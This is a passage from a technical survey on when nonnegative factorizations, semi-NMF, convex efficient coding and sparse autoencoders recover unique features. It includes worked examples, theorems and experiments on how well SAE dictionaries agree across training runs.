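The features of many neural networks have the same rotational freedom. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar feature vectors to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The usual training objectives depend only on inner products between feature vectors, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the objective unchanged, and individual features need not mean anything.

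In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) remove this freedom by setting negative outputs to zero. They show that training with one common objective is then equivalent to symmetric NMF of a matrix that records how often two altered images come from the same original, relative to how common each is. They assume that each such pair is two independent draws from one hidden class. With one feature per class, an optimal solution makes each feature proportional to the probability that the image belongs to that class.

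This solution is unique up to order if every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. This condition is separability again, and the proof is similar to that of Plumbley's theorem. If there are more features than classes, the solution is not unique, because several features can share one class. But the same argument shows that no feature can mix two classes.

In one experiment, the researchers set the classes by pairing images with the same label from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The nonnegative features were active mostly in ten dimensions, as the theory predicts, while ordinary features had no such cutoff.

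The evidence from ordinary training is less direct. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the researchers measured how much information about an image each feature carries that the other features don't. Higher scores mean more distinct features:

| Features scored | Ordinary | Nonnegative |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
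| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The top features were far more distinct, but the average over all features hardly changed. On dSprites, which contains simple synthetic images with known factors, another measure of how well single features match single factors rose from 0.037 to 0.065, still very low given a maximum of 1. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. A simple classifier trained on the nonnegative features was right 69.4% of the time on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.7% for ordinary features.

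Wang and colleagues also compared nonnegativity with an ℓ1 penalty on CIFAR-10. About 70% of the nonnegative features were zero, compared with only 0.03% of the penalized ones. Counting zeros favors nonnegativity, because cutting off negative values produces exact zeros, while a penalty on signed outputs may only make them small.

They checked the assumption about pure images by counting the active features in CIFAR-10 images. Around 70% had fewer than 20, and the purest had two. The theorem requires images with only one, so the assumption held at best approximately. The scores also measure how distinct the features are within one network, whereas identifiability means that two equally good networks would have the same features.

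## What happens when only the codes must be nonnegative?

Nonnegative ICA works because whitening leaves only a rotation to find. Without whitening, semi-NMF allows every invertible Q that keeps the codes nonnegative, and these always include some that mix the atoms.

### Why semi-NMF is never unique by itself

Take any exact semi-NMF in which no two atoms are multiples of each other. Let w₁ and w₂ be two of its atoms, and let h₁ and h₂ be the matching rows of H, both nonzero. For any positive ε,

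w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ + εh₂) + (w₂ − εw₁)h₂.

The right-hand side gives the same data, and h₁ + εh₂ is nonnegative. The new dictionary contains no multiple of w₂, so it is not just a reordering or rescaling of the old one. Every semi-NMF with at least two such components therefore has infinitely many alternatives.

The same identity gave the support condition for NMF, where a well-placed zero in w₂ could block the change. When only the codes must be nonnegative, nothing blocks the change, so ε can be as large as we like. Each ε gives one of the wider cones that Donoho and Stodden pointed out.

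More data don't help either. In the following example, each atom appears alone in one data point, so the codes are separable:

| | First atom | Second atom | Code of (3, 6) | Code of (4, −2) | Code of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| ε = 1 | (1, 2) | (1, −3) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| ε = 10 | (1, 2) | (−8, −21) | (3, 0) | (20, 2) | (11, 1) |

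### Sparsity and volume as second criteria

A sparsity criterion usually penalizes this change, because the new first row is nonzero wherever either old row is. For ε = 1, the number of nonzero coefficients rises from four to five.

The ℓ1 norm also rises if we keep all atoms at length one. Before rescaling, the new atom w₂ − εw₁ is longer than 1 − ε, so rescaling it lowers the sum of h₂ by less than ε times that sum. The sum of h₁ grows by ε times the original sum of h₂, so the total rises. In the example, with unit-length atoms, it rises from 15.7 to 25.1.

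A volume criterion also penalizes the change, but only if we fix the scale of the codes. Subtracting a multiple of one atom from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so |det W| is 5 in all three rows of the table. Fu and colleagues require each row of H to sum to one, so we divide each row by its total and multiply the corresponding atom by the same total. The volume is then 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 for the original dictionary and 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 for ε = 1.

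Minimizing either criterion can still give the wrong dictionary. Suppose the second component occurs only where the first does. For a small enough ε, we can then replace w₂ with w₂ + εw₁ and h₁ with h₁ − εh₂ without making any code negative. This reverses the change above, so it lowers both the ℓ1 norm and the volume. For example, replacing w₂ with w₁ + w₂ turns the codes (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are sparser but wrong. Nonnegative codes therefore need a second criterion, which works only if it favors the true codes.

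### Computing a semi-NMF

Semi-NMF came from clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each data point to the nearest of r centers, which amounts to approximating X by WH with the centers as atoms and a single 1 in each code. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, relaxed this by letting each code contain any nonnegative numbers. Their algorithm has four steps:

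1. Run k-means, and add 0.2 to every entry of the resulting codes.
2. Keep H fixed and compute the best dictionary by least squares, W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹.
3. Keep W fixed and multiply each entry of H by the square root of the matching entry of [(WᵀX)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H] divided by that of [(WᵀX)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H]. Here A⁺ keeps the positive entries of A, and A⁻ keeps the sizes of its negative entries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

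The factor in step 3 is never negative, so the codes stay nonnegative. It equals one when the derivative of the error with respect to the entry it multiplies is zero. Ding and his coauthors prove that neither step increases the error.

Gillis and Kumar point out that an entry that reaches zero stays there, and that a falling error does not guarantee convergence to a stationary point. They instead update H one row at a time. For each row, they subtract the other components from the data, compute the best coefficients for the remaining atom, and set any negative ones to zero.

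The resulting codes were far from sparse. On seven data sets, Ding and colleagues found that between 82% and 99.9% of the coefficients were nonzero, even after they discarded very small values. For convex-NMF, which requires each atom to be a nonnegative combination of data points, the share was 49% to 64%. This requirement keeps the atoms' cone within the data's cone. But convex-NMF can fit the data exactly with linearly independent atoms only if the two cones are equal, that is, if the data are separable.

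### How many atoms are needed?

The smallest number of atoms in an exact semi-NMF of X is much easier to determine than the nonnegative rank. Gillis and Kumar prove that the smallest number is either the rank of X or one more.

One extra atom is enough to make the codes in any factorization nonnegative. If the new atom is minus the sum of the others, all the atoms sum to zero, so we can add the same amount to every coefficient of a code without changing the data point. A large enough amount makes the code nonnegative.

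The extra atom is unnecessary exactly when all nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, which a linear program can check. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) surround the origin, so they need three atoms in two dimensions. When the extra atom is necessary, the atoms can't all lie strictly on one side of such a hyperplane, because then the nonzero data points would too. Every data point then has infinitely many nonnegative codes even if we know the dictionary, by the argument in the section on known dictionaries.

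Nonnegative data never need the extra atom. For almost all such data, the best semi-NMF with a given number of atoms also fits as well as the best factorization without sign constraints. Gillis and Kumar therefore question whether semi-NMF of nonnegative data makes sense and suggest adding structure such as sparse codes. Their exact construction usually puts only one zero in each row of H, but the sufficiently scattered condition requires at least r − 1.

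Approximate semi-NMF of signed data is harder. Finding the best approximation with a single atom is already NP-hard, and sometimes no best approximation exists. For example, suppose the data points are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and the atoms are (1, δ) and (−1, δ) with δ > 0. The codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/(2δ), 1/(2δ)) then reproduce the third point exactly and miss each of the other two by δ. Shrinking δ makes the error as small as we like but never zero, and the third code grows without limit. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice.

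### An autoencoder with an energy cost

*Convex Efficient Coding* uses an energy cost as the second criterion. Suppose the data are x = Wh, where the true sources h may have either sign. An encoder computes latents z = Ex + a, and a decoder reconstructs the data as x = Gz + c. Among all exact reconstructions with z ≥ 0, the autoencoder minimizes

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖G‖²),

where ‖E‖² and ‖G‖² are the sums of the squared weights. There must be more latents than sources.

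Let h̄ be the sources with their means subtracted, Σ their covariance matrix, and K = WᵀW the matrix of inner products between the atoms. Each latent is a combination mᵀh̄ of the sources plus an offset. The offset must cancel the latent's most negative value, so its cost is (min mᵀh̄)², where the minimum is over the data points. If the rows m form a matrix M and P = MᵀM, the lowest cost for a given M is

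trace(P(Σ + λK⁻¹)) + λ trace(P⁻¹K) + the sum of (min mᵀh̄)² over the latents.

Rotating the latents leaves P unchanged, so it affects only the last term. Nonnegativity therefore determines the axes through the cost of the offsets.

### The ellipse condition

If each latent represents one source, the best strength dⱼ for source j satisfies

dⱼ⁴ = λKⱼⱼ / (Σⱼⱼ + (min h̄ⱼ)² + λ(K⁻¹)ⱼⱼ).

(We flip the sign of a source if necessary, so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum.) Let D be the diagonal matrix of these strengths, and define

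F = λD⁻²KD⁻² − λK⁻¹ − Σ.

The points v with vᵀF⁻¹v = 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources. The j-th diagonal entry of F is (min h̄ⱼ)², so the ellipse extends along the j-th axis exactly as far as the smallest value of the j-th source. The off-diagonal entries determine how it tilts.

The theorem states that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if

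- the convex hull of the centered sources contains the ellipse, and
- the two touch only at the points where the ellipse extends farthest along a coordinate axis.

Recovery means that each latent depends on at most one source and that every source has a latent that depends on it. A latent is then a scaled source, shifted so that its smallest value in the data is zero. Here the data and the atoms determine a single ellipsoid, whereas the rotation theorem in the previous section allows a family of them.

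The farthest the ellipse extends in the direction −m is √(mᵀFm), so the first requirement says that, for every m,

(min mᵀh̄)² ≥ mᵀFm.

This inequality leads to a short proof:

1. If it holds, the offsets cost at least trace(PF) in total. By the definition of F, the whole cost is then at least λ trace(PD⁻²KD⁻²) + λ trace(P⁻¹K).
2. This bound is strictly convex in P, and its only minimum is at P = D². With one latent per source, the autoencoder reaches the bound.
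3. Any other optimum must have the same P, and each of its latents must satisfy the inequality with equality. By the contact requirement, each latent then depends on one source.
4. If the inequality fails for some m, we can add a faint latent √η·m. For small η, this changes the cost by about η((min mᵀh̄)² − mᵀFm), which is negative, so the solution with one latent per source is not optimal.

The contact requirement is slightly stronger than necessary. If the two shapes touch in only one extra direction, no mixed set of latents has P = D², so the autoencoder still recovers the sources.

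The inequality also covers a case where no ellipse exists. Suppose two features have perpendicular atoms and are either 0 or 1. Each occurs alone in 5% of the data points, and they occur together in 10%. Their covariance is so large that vᵀF⁻¹v = 1 describes a hyperbola, which no convex hull of data points can contain. But the inequality holds for every m and is strict except along the axes, so the autoencoder recovers both features. If the second feature never occurs without the first, the inequality fails. A latent for the first feature minus a little of the second lowers the objective, so the energy criterion fails on nested components, as the ℓ1 and volume criteria do.

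### Why aligned atoms can help or hurt

Earlier scattering conditions compare the codes with a shape that does not depend on the dictionary. Here the ellipse depends on the angles between the atoms. For two sources with the same variance σ², the same minimum −m and covariance s, and atoms of length one with inner product c,

F₁₂ = c(σ² + m²) + 2λc/(1 − c²) − s.

The two parts come from opposing effects. When a latent combines both sources with the same sign, a positive c makes the weights smaller, while a positive s makes the latent vary more and so raises the activity penalty. Alignment between the atoms can therefore upset the balance between these effects or restore it.

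Suppose each source takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and λ is close to zero. If all nine combinations are equally frequent, their convex hull is a square, and the ellipse fits inside it as long as F₁₂ lies between −1 and 1. If we remove (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the square loses two opposite corners, and the ellipse must tilt toward the other two, which requires F₁₂ to be at least 1/2.

| Combinations in the data | Inner products c that allow recovery |
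|---|---|
| All nine | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| All except (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.5 to 0.82 |

In numerical experiments with two sources, the autoencoder with perpendicular atoms recovered the sources in the first data set but mixed them in the second. At c = 0.7, it did the reverse. The theorem predicts both results.

The theorem requires W to have full column rank, meaning that its atoms are linearly independent. In the formula for F₁₂, the term 2λc/(1 − c²) grows without limit as the two atoms become parallel, and the condition eventually fails. If the atoms are dependent, K has no inverse, so the theorem does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries.

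*Convex Efficient Coding* also extends the result to imperfect reconstruction by replacing the exact fit with a squared error. The ellipse then also depends on the strength of the penalties. In one simulation, a weakly regularized autoencoder separated the sources, while a more strongly regularized one mixed them.

Verifying the condition requires knowing the true sources and atoms. With enough latents, the problem is convex in the matrix of inner products between the codes, so every locally optimal matrix is globally optimal. But the paper does not give an efficient convex algorithm, because even deciding whether a given matrix can come from nonnegative codes is NP-hard.

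### When one variable becomes two latents

In the theorem, each latent is an affine function of the data. A nonlinear encoder can instead represent a signed variable with two latents, one for high values and one for low values. Similarly, some cells in the retina respond to increases in light and others to decreases.

*Convex Efficient Coding* analyzes this choice for a single variable y. The code z(y) can be any nonnegative function, and the decoder gᵀz + c must recover y exactly. The code and decoder are chosen to minimize the average of ‖z‖² + λ‖g‖². The best code is either one latent proportional to y − min y, or two latents proportional to max(y − b, 0) and max(b − y, 0) for some split point b.

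Let u = y − min y. If we scale a latent by α, its activity cost is proportional to α² and its decoder cost is λ/α². The lowest total is 2√λ times the root mean square of the unscaled latent. Now suppose that we start with one latent and move b slightly above the minimum. The second latent is then active only when y takes its smallest value, which happens with probability q, so its root mean square is b√q. The root mean square of the first latent falls by about b·mean(u)/√mean(u²). Two latents are therefore cheaper if

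q < mean(u)² / mean(u²),

and otherwise a single latent is best.

| Variable | q | Threshold | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30% of cases, otherwise uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.53 | two latents |
| 0 in 60% of cases, otherwise uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | one latent |
| −1 in 5% of cases, 0 in 90%, 1 in 5% | 0.05 | 0.91 | two latents |

The paper summarizes the rule as dense variables splitting and sparse ones staying whole, where "sparse" means often at the minimum. The signed variable in the last row is usually zero, but it splits because zero is not its minimum. A single latent would have to be active in 95% of cases. Splitting the variable into two latents, each active in only 5% of cases, reduces the objective by more than half.

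The two latents have opposite decoder atoms, so nonnegativity alone does not determine their values. The activity penalty determines them by keeping at least one latent at zero.

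## What do these theorems say about sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector x of another model by Wh + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias. The encoder first computes u = Vx + a, which has one entry per latent, using a learned matrix V and vector a. An activation function then turns u into the code h.

### Activation functions as penalties

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the common activation functions each take an input u and return the vector h ≥ 0 that minimizes ½‖h − u‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

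| Activation function | What it does to u | Penalty | Result for u = (3, 1.2, 1.1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with shift λ = 1 | subtracts λ, then sets negative entries to zero | λ times the sum of the entries | (2, 0.2, 0.1, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ = 1 | keeps entries of at least θ | θ²/2 for each nonzero entry | (3, 1.2, 1.1, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | keeps the k largest entries, then sets negative ones to zero | infinite for more than k nonzero entries | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |

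In JumpReLU, for example, keeping a positive entry uᵢ adds θ²/2 to the objective and zeroing it adds uᵢ²/2, so JumpReLU keeps the entry only if uᵢ is at least θ. If we remove the constraint h ≥ 0 from the TopK problem, the solution becomes (3, 0, 0, −2). Zhu and colleagues call this signed version AbsTopK.

At λ = 0, the ReLU penalty disappears, leaving only the constraint h ≥ 0. A plain ReLU autoencoder that has nothing else encouraging sparsity is therefore a semi-NMF with a bias and an encoder. In practice, the learned vector a can act as a shift, and many developers add an ℓ1 penalty to the training loss.

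The correspondence covers only one step of a sparse coding algorithm. If V = Wᵀ and a = −Wᵀb, u is the result of one gradient step on the fitting error, starting from h = 0. Sparse coding algorithms repeat such steps until the code stops changing, whereas an SAE takes only one and learns V and a separately from W to compensate. Its code need not be the sparsest or best-fitting one for its own dictionary, so a theorem about ideal codes may not describe the codes the SAE computes.

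### Which assumptions hold

| Assumption in earlier theorems | Does it hold for a typical SAE? |
|---|---|
| Nonnegative codes | yes |
| Many exact zeros in the codes | yes |
| Nonnegative atoms | no |
| Linearly independent atoms | no |
| Exact fit | no |

Unlike the two-factor theorem, the minimum-volume theorem doesn't require nonnegative atoms, and sparse codes could easily satisfy its sufficiently scattered condition (SSC). But it does require linearly independent atoms, which is impossible when an SAE has more atoms than the activations have dimensions. Nelson and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional activations.

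When atoms are linearly dependent, the factorization may not be unique even if the codes satisfy the SSC. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and each appears alone in one data point. The code matrix is the identity, so the codes are separable and satisfy the SSC. But the atoms (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) also fit exactly, since every data point is the average of two of them. Minimizing volume doesn't rule out either dictionary, because det(WᵀW) is zero for both. The proof of the minimum-volume theorem also fails, because the new code matrix is singular and so no invertible matrix can turn the old codes into it. This new code matrix is half the 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3 from the earlier sections, with its columns reordered. The ellipse condition from the previous section also excludes dependent atoms.

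A ReLU network can produce this wrong answer. If the rows of V are the four diagonal atoms, each multiplied by 1/2, the network reconstructs every data point perfectly with two active latents. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume that the true features are nonnegative and so sparse that at most one is usually active. The loss is then approximately a sum over the features, and this sum is zero exactly when the network reproduces each feature's atom on its own. Some networks do this without recovering any true feature. In the example, the true atoms can be identified by sparsity because they need only one active latent per data point. TopK with k = 1 would therefore exclude the diagonal atoms, but k = 2 would allow them.

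The bias b introduces another ambiguity, because we can add a constant c to all of an atom's coefficients and subtract c times the atom from b without changing the reconstruction. Sparsity usually prevents this too, because the latent would then be active for almost every input.

The facet-based and sparse separable theorems allow dependent atoms, but SAEs are unlikely to meet their other assumptions. For example, a TopK SAE with k = 40 normally uses 40 atoms for each input, so no atom appears alone.

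### Trading signs for atoms

Suppose X = WZ is an exact factorization with K atoms, in which each column of Z has at most k nonzero entries of either sign. Let Z⁺ contain the positive entries of Z, and Z⁻ the sizes of its negative entries. Then

X = WZ⁺ + (−W)Z⁻,

which is a factorization with nonnegative codes and 2K atoms, one pair w and −w for each original atom. Each data point uses as many atoms as before, and its code has the same ℓ1 norm. If we are free to double the dictionary, nonnegativity therefore excludes nothing. Any data that signed sparse codes can fit, nonnegative ones can fit equally well, and two rival signed dictionaries become two rival nonnegative solutions.

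With a fixed number of atoms, nonnegativity does exclude solutions. Suppose the data lie along the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and each data point may use only one atom:

| Codes | Two atoms | Three atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | exact fit, unique up to order, scale and sign | exact fit, but one atom is arbitrary |
| Nonnegative | no exact fit | exact fit, unique up to order and scale |

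Which constraint works better depends on the features and the size of the dictionary. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts are axes with two ends, such as male and female, and that nonnegative codes split each axis into two atoms. If most features are either present or absent, signed codes allow combinations that never occur. With the same dictionary and k atoms active at a time, signed codes describe 2ᵏ times as many cones as nonnegative codes, or about a trillion times as many for k = 40.

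The one certain benefit of nonnegativity is that it removes the sign ambiguity. With signed codes, we can flip the sign of any atom and all its coefficients without changing the data or the sparsity, so a dictionary of K atoms has 2ᴷ equivalent versions. Nonnegative codes rule this out because the flip would make the coefficients negative. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, assume nonnegative codes for this reason in a theorem about SAEs that order their latents by frequency. Their proof takes uniqueness up to order, sign and scale from sparse coding theory. Nonnegative codes then fix the signs, unit-length atoms fix the scale, and the frequencies fix the order.

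### What opposite atoms break

A dictionary that contains both w and −w violates the one-sided condition from the section on known dictionaries, so nonnegativity alone never makes the code unique.

The usual conditions for signed sparse codes fail too. Coherence takes its maximum value of 1. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse vector v. If v has a 1 for each of the two opposite atoms and zeros elsewhere, then Wv = 0 and the lower bound fails. Atoms that are only nearly opposite also cause trouble. For two atoms of length one with inner product −c, the same v shows that δ must be at least c.

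Sparsity therefore has to select the code. If two opposite atoms are both active, subtracting the smaller coefficient from both gives a sparser code with a smaller ℓ1 norm. This code is correct only if the two features never occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true code (0.5, 1, 0.8) produces the data point (0.5, 0.2), and an SAE with V = Wᵀ returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The fit is perfect, but the second feature, which is the strongest in the true code, now has a smaller coefficient than the first. A better encoder could not fix this, because the data point contains no information about the 0.8 that canceled between the two opposite atoms.

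Another of their examples has three unit-length atoms 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, which violates the one-sided condition even though no two are opposite. The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), but the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error comes from the encoder, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reproduce the data point exactly and (0.3, 0, 0) does not.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE solution is unique and correct for dictionaries whose atoms have no positive inner products, but only in the limit where almost no data point contains more than one feature. People use SAEs on data that is far from this limit. If there are 4,096 independent features and an average of 40 are active in each data point, the chance that a data point contains at most one is roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

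### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues proved two theorems about whether SAEs trained on the same data must give the same result. One, an impossibility theorem, shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. With some dictionaries, for every continuous encoder with at most k active latents, there is another encoder that gives the same reconstructions but activates different atoms for some inputs. This requires only that the reconstructions make some use of a certain plane.

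We can see why for k = 2 with atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The data point (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first two atoms and also the sum of the last two. Either pair spans the plane, so either can reproduce any data point.

The impossibility theorem also holds for nonnegative codes, although this argument uses signed ones. Writing (3, 0) with the last two atoms takes coefficients of 2 and −1, and with nonnegative codes only the first atom can produce it. To extend the result, we apply the splitting argument and add the opposite of every atom to the dictionary. Both signed codes then become nonnegative codes with the same number of active latents, and they remain continuous.

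The other theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree. Both must have the same number of unit-length atoms and exactly k active latents per data point, and reconstruct all the data to within ε. The main assumptions are:

- **Approximate restricted isometry:** the restricted isometry inequality holds at level δ < 1 for all vectors v that use only atoms active in one or the other of two data points. The ordinary property would require checking every combination of atoms.
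- **Rich supports:** for every atom, some two data points have only that atom in common. For every two atoms, some two data points contain one each and have no atoms in common.
- **Diverse codes:** among data points with the same k active atoms, the codes fill a region of positive volume.

The data must also be bounded, and ε must be small. The dictionaries and the codes then agree up to order and sign, with errors proportional to ε.

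The proof is geometric. The data points with a given set of active atoms fill part of a k-dimensional subspace. The other SAE must reproduce these points accurately, so it must have k atoms that span nearly the same subspace. Where two such subspaces meet in a single line, that line contains an atom, and the corresponding subspaces of the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line. When Nelson and colleagues formalized the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, they found that their original diversity assumption was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

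The theorem applies only when the error is very small. For k = 40 and δ = 0.5, the error ε must be below about 0.0027ζ, where ζ measures how much codes with the same active atoms vary. For data of length one, ζ can't be much larger than 1.4, so the error must be below 0.4% of the data's length. The language-model SAEs in the same paper have typical errors of about 40%.

This theorem does not require nonnegative codes, but its conclusion is slightly stronger if both SAEs have them. If the best match reverses an atom's sign, the atom's coefficient in one SAE must be close to minus its coefficient in the other. Since neither coefficient is negative, both must be close to zero. An atom with a clearly positive coefficient on at least one input is therefore identified along with its sign.

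But nonnegativity also makes the assumptions harder to satisfy. The assumption about supports implies that any two atoms occur in some pair of data points, so the isometry condition applies to every pair of atoms. Two opposite atoms violate this condition even if they are never active together. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms, and they use AbsTopK so that one signed latent can replace each such pair.

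The isometry condition seems stricter than necessary for nonnegative codes. If w and −w are never active together, the difference between two codes can't be positive for both atoms, so it never equals the vector that W maps to zero. A theorem for nonnegative codes could impose the condition only on differences that occur, but neither this theorem nor the next one does.

### A unique efficient dictionary

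Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that the activations have an exact factorization with r unit-length atoms and nonnegative codes, each with at most k nonzero entries. They also assume that ‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some γ > 0 and every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. Finally, they assume that the codes are rich, meaning that for every set of k atoms, the codes that use exactly those atoms can't be covered by finitely many subspaces of dimension less than k.

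Now take another exact factorization of the same kind, with r′ atoms, at most k′ nonzero entries per code, and the corresponding lower bound for vectors with 2k′ nonzero entries. The theorem states that it is the same factorization, up to order, if any of the following holds:

- r′ = r and k′ = k
- k′ < k
- r′ < r and k′ < 2k

In effect, no alternative can use fewer atoms per data point, and an alternative with a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

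The proof uses the nonnegativity of the codes only once:

1. **Matching subspaces.** By richness, the span of any k true atoms lies in the span of some k′ alternative atoms. This step uses only the fact that a finite number of smaller subspaces can't cover a whole subspace. It also implies that k′ is at least k.
2. **Matching lines.** If r′ = r and k′ = k, the spans are equal. Intersecting two of them that share one true atom gives a line, which must also contain one alternative atom.
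3. **Choosing the sign.** Two vectors of length one on the same line are either equal or opposite. Opposite atoms would require coefficients of opposite signs, so nonnegativity makes them equal.
4. **Matching codes.** The lower bound on ‖Wv‖ allows only one code with at most k nonzero entries for each data point.
5. **Comparing sizes.** If k′ < 2k, one can link each true atom to the alternative atoms needed to write it. Any 2k true atoms are independent, so they have at least 2k links between them, while any k true atoms involve at most k′ alternative atoms. A new variant of Hall's theorem about matchings then assigns each true atom its own alternative atom, so r′ is at least r.

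With signed codes, the same proof would give the same result up to sign. As in the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, the uniqueness comes from sparsity, the isometry condition and the variety of the codes.

Both extra assumptions are strong. The lower bound excludes opposite atoms, so the theorem doesn't apply if the activations contain a two-ended feature, which nonnegative codes would have to split into two opposite atoms. The richness assumption covers every set of k atoms, and with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 10⁹⁶ such sets. Peng and colleagues state it for all possible inputs, and no finite data set could satisfy it. Nelson and colleagues need far fewer combinations of atoms.

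Peng and colleagues also study SAEs with fewer latents than features. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all but the m most common features. Under regularity conditions on the data, an SAE with m latents, a nearly optimal loss and the same sparsity as the true codes recovers every feature for which pᵢ is at least a constant times T(m). In the proof, nonnegativity rules out a reversed atom and helps show that the latent exceeds a threshold on nearly the same inputs as the true feature.

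When one feature occurs only together with another, such as "dog" with "animal," the atoms are not unique even if the codes are sparse. If w₁ is the parent's atom and w₂ the child's, we can replace w₂ with w₂ − λw₁ and h₁ with h₁ + λh₂, the same change that made semi-NMF ambiguous. For λ ≥ 0, the number of active latents doesn't change, because the parent is already active whenever the child is. Nonnegativity reduces the ambiguity by ruling out negative λ if the child's coefficient can be arbitrarily large compared with the parent's, because some parent coefficients would become negative. Signed codes would allow λ of either sign. Peng and colleagues show that large enough SAEs still recover the inputs on which each common parent and child feature is active, even though the atoms remain uncertain.

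### Activations after a ReLU

If the SAE's input comes from a layer that ends in a ReLU, the data are nonnegative too. We can then require a nonnegative dictionary, set the bias to zero, and use the full theory of NMF. The dictionary can't contain opposite atoms, and the one-sided condition holds automatically.

But an overcomplete dictionary still causes problems. Let m now be the number of neurons in the layer. The factorization X = IX, in which every neuron is an atom, is always an exact NMF with m atoms. If the dictionary has more than m atoms, we can add arbitrary atoms that no data point uses. An NMF with m or more atoms is therefore never unique, except when it has exactly m atoms and they are the individual neurons. A sparsity constraint could rule out the neurons as atoms if more neurons than true features are active at a time, but nonnegativity can't.

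The two-factor theorem can apply when there are fewer atoms than neurons. For 3,000 neurons and 500 atoms, it would require rank 500 and SSC for both factors, so every atom would have to be zero in at least 499 neurons. This is possible in a ReLU layer because its activations can be exactly zero. But the main reason for using an SAE is to find more features than the layer has neurons, and a dictionary this small can't do that.

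Data can also be nonnegative without having been produced by adding nonnegative features. Suppose one feature adds (2, −1) to the inputs of two neurons and another adds (−1, 3). Alone, they produce the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 3) after the ReLU. Together, they produce (1, 2) rather than the sum (2, 3), because each feature lowers the input to the other's neuron. An NMF of these outputs could be unique and still misrepresent how the features combine.

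## What happens in experiments when sparse autoencoder latents may be negative?

The uniqueness theorems for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not establish whether nonnegative latents make trained dictionaries more reproducible. One can test this by training SAEs several times with and without the constraint and comparing how similar the dictionaries are across runs.

### How much do two runs agree?

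The order of the latents is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. They matched the encoder vectors and the atoms separately, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

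Even so, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Agreement between runs fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. All these SAEs have nonnegative latents, so nonnegativity alone does not make runs agree.

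Low agreement between runs means that a convincing description of a latent is weak evidence that another run would find it. In one run, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words. Low agreement doesn't prove that the best dictionary is ambiguous, however, because the training loss is non-convex, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to its many local optima.

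Peng and colleagues report more favorable results from comparing SAEs of different sizes. They trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn each text into one vector, and measured the share of atoms in an SAE with 4,096 latents that had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. With the same threshold of 0.7, the share was 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activity instead of the direction of their atoms, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

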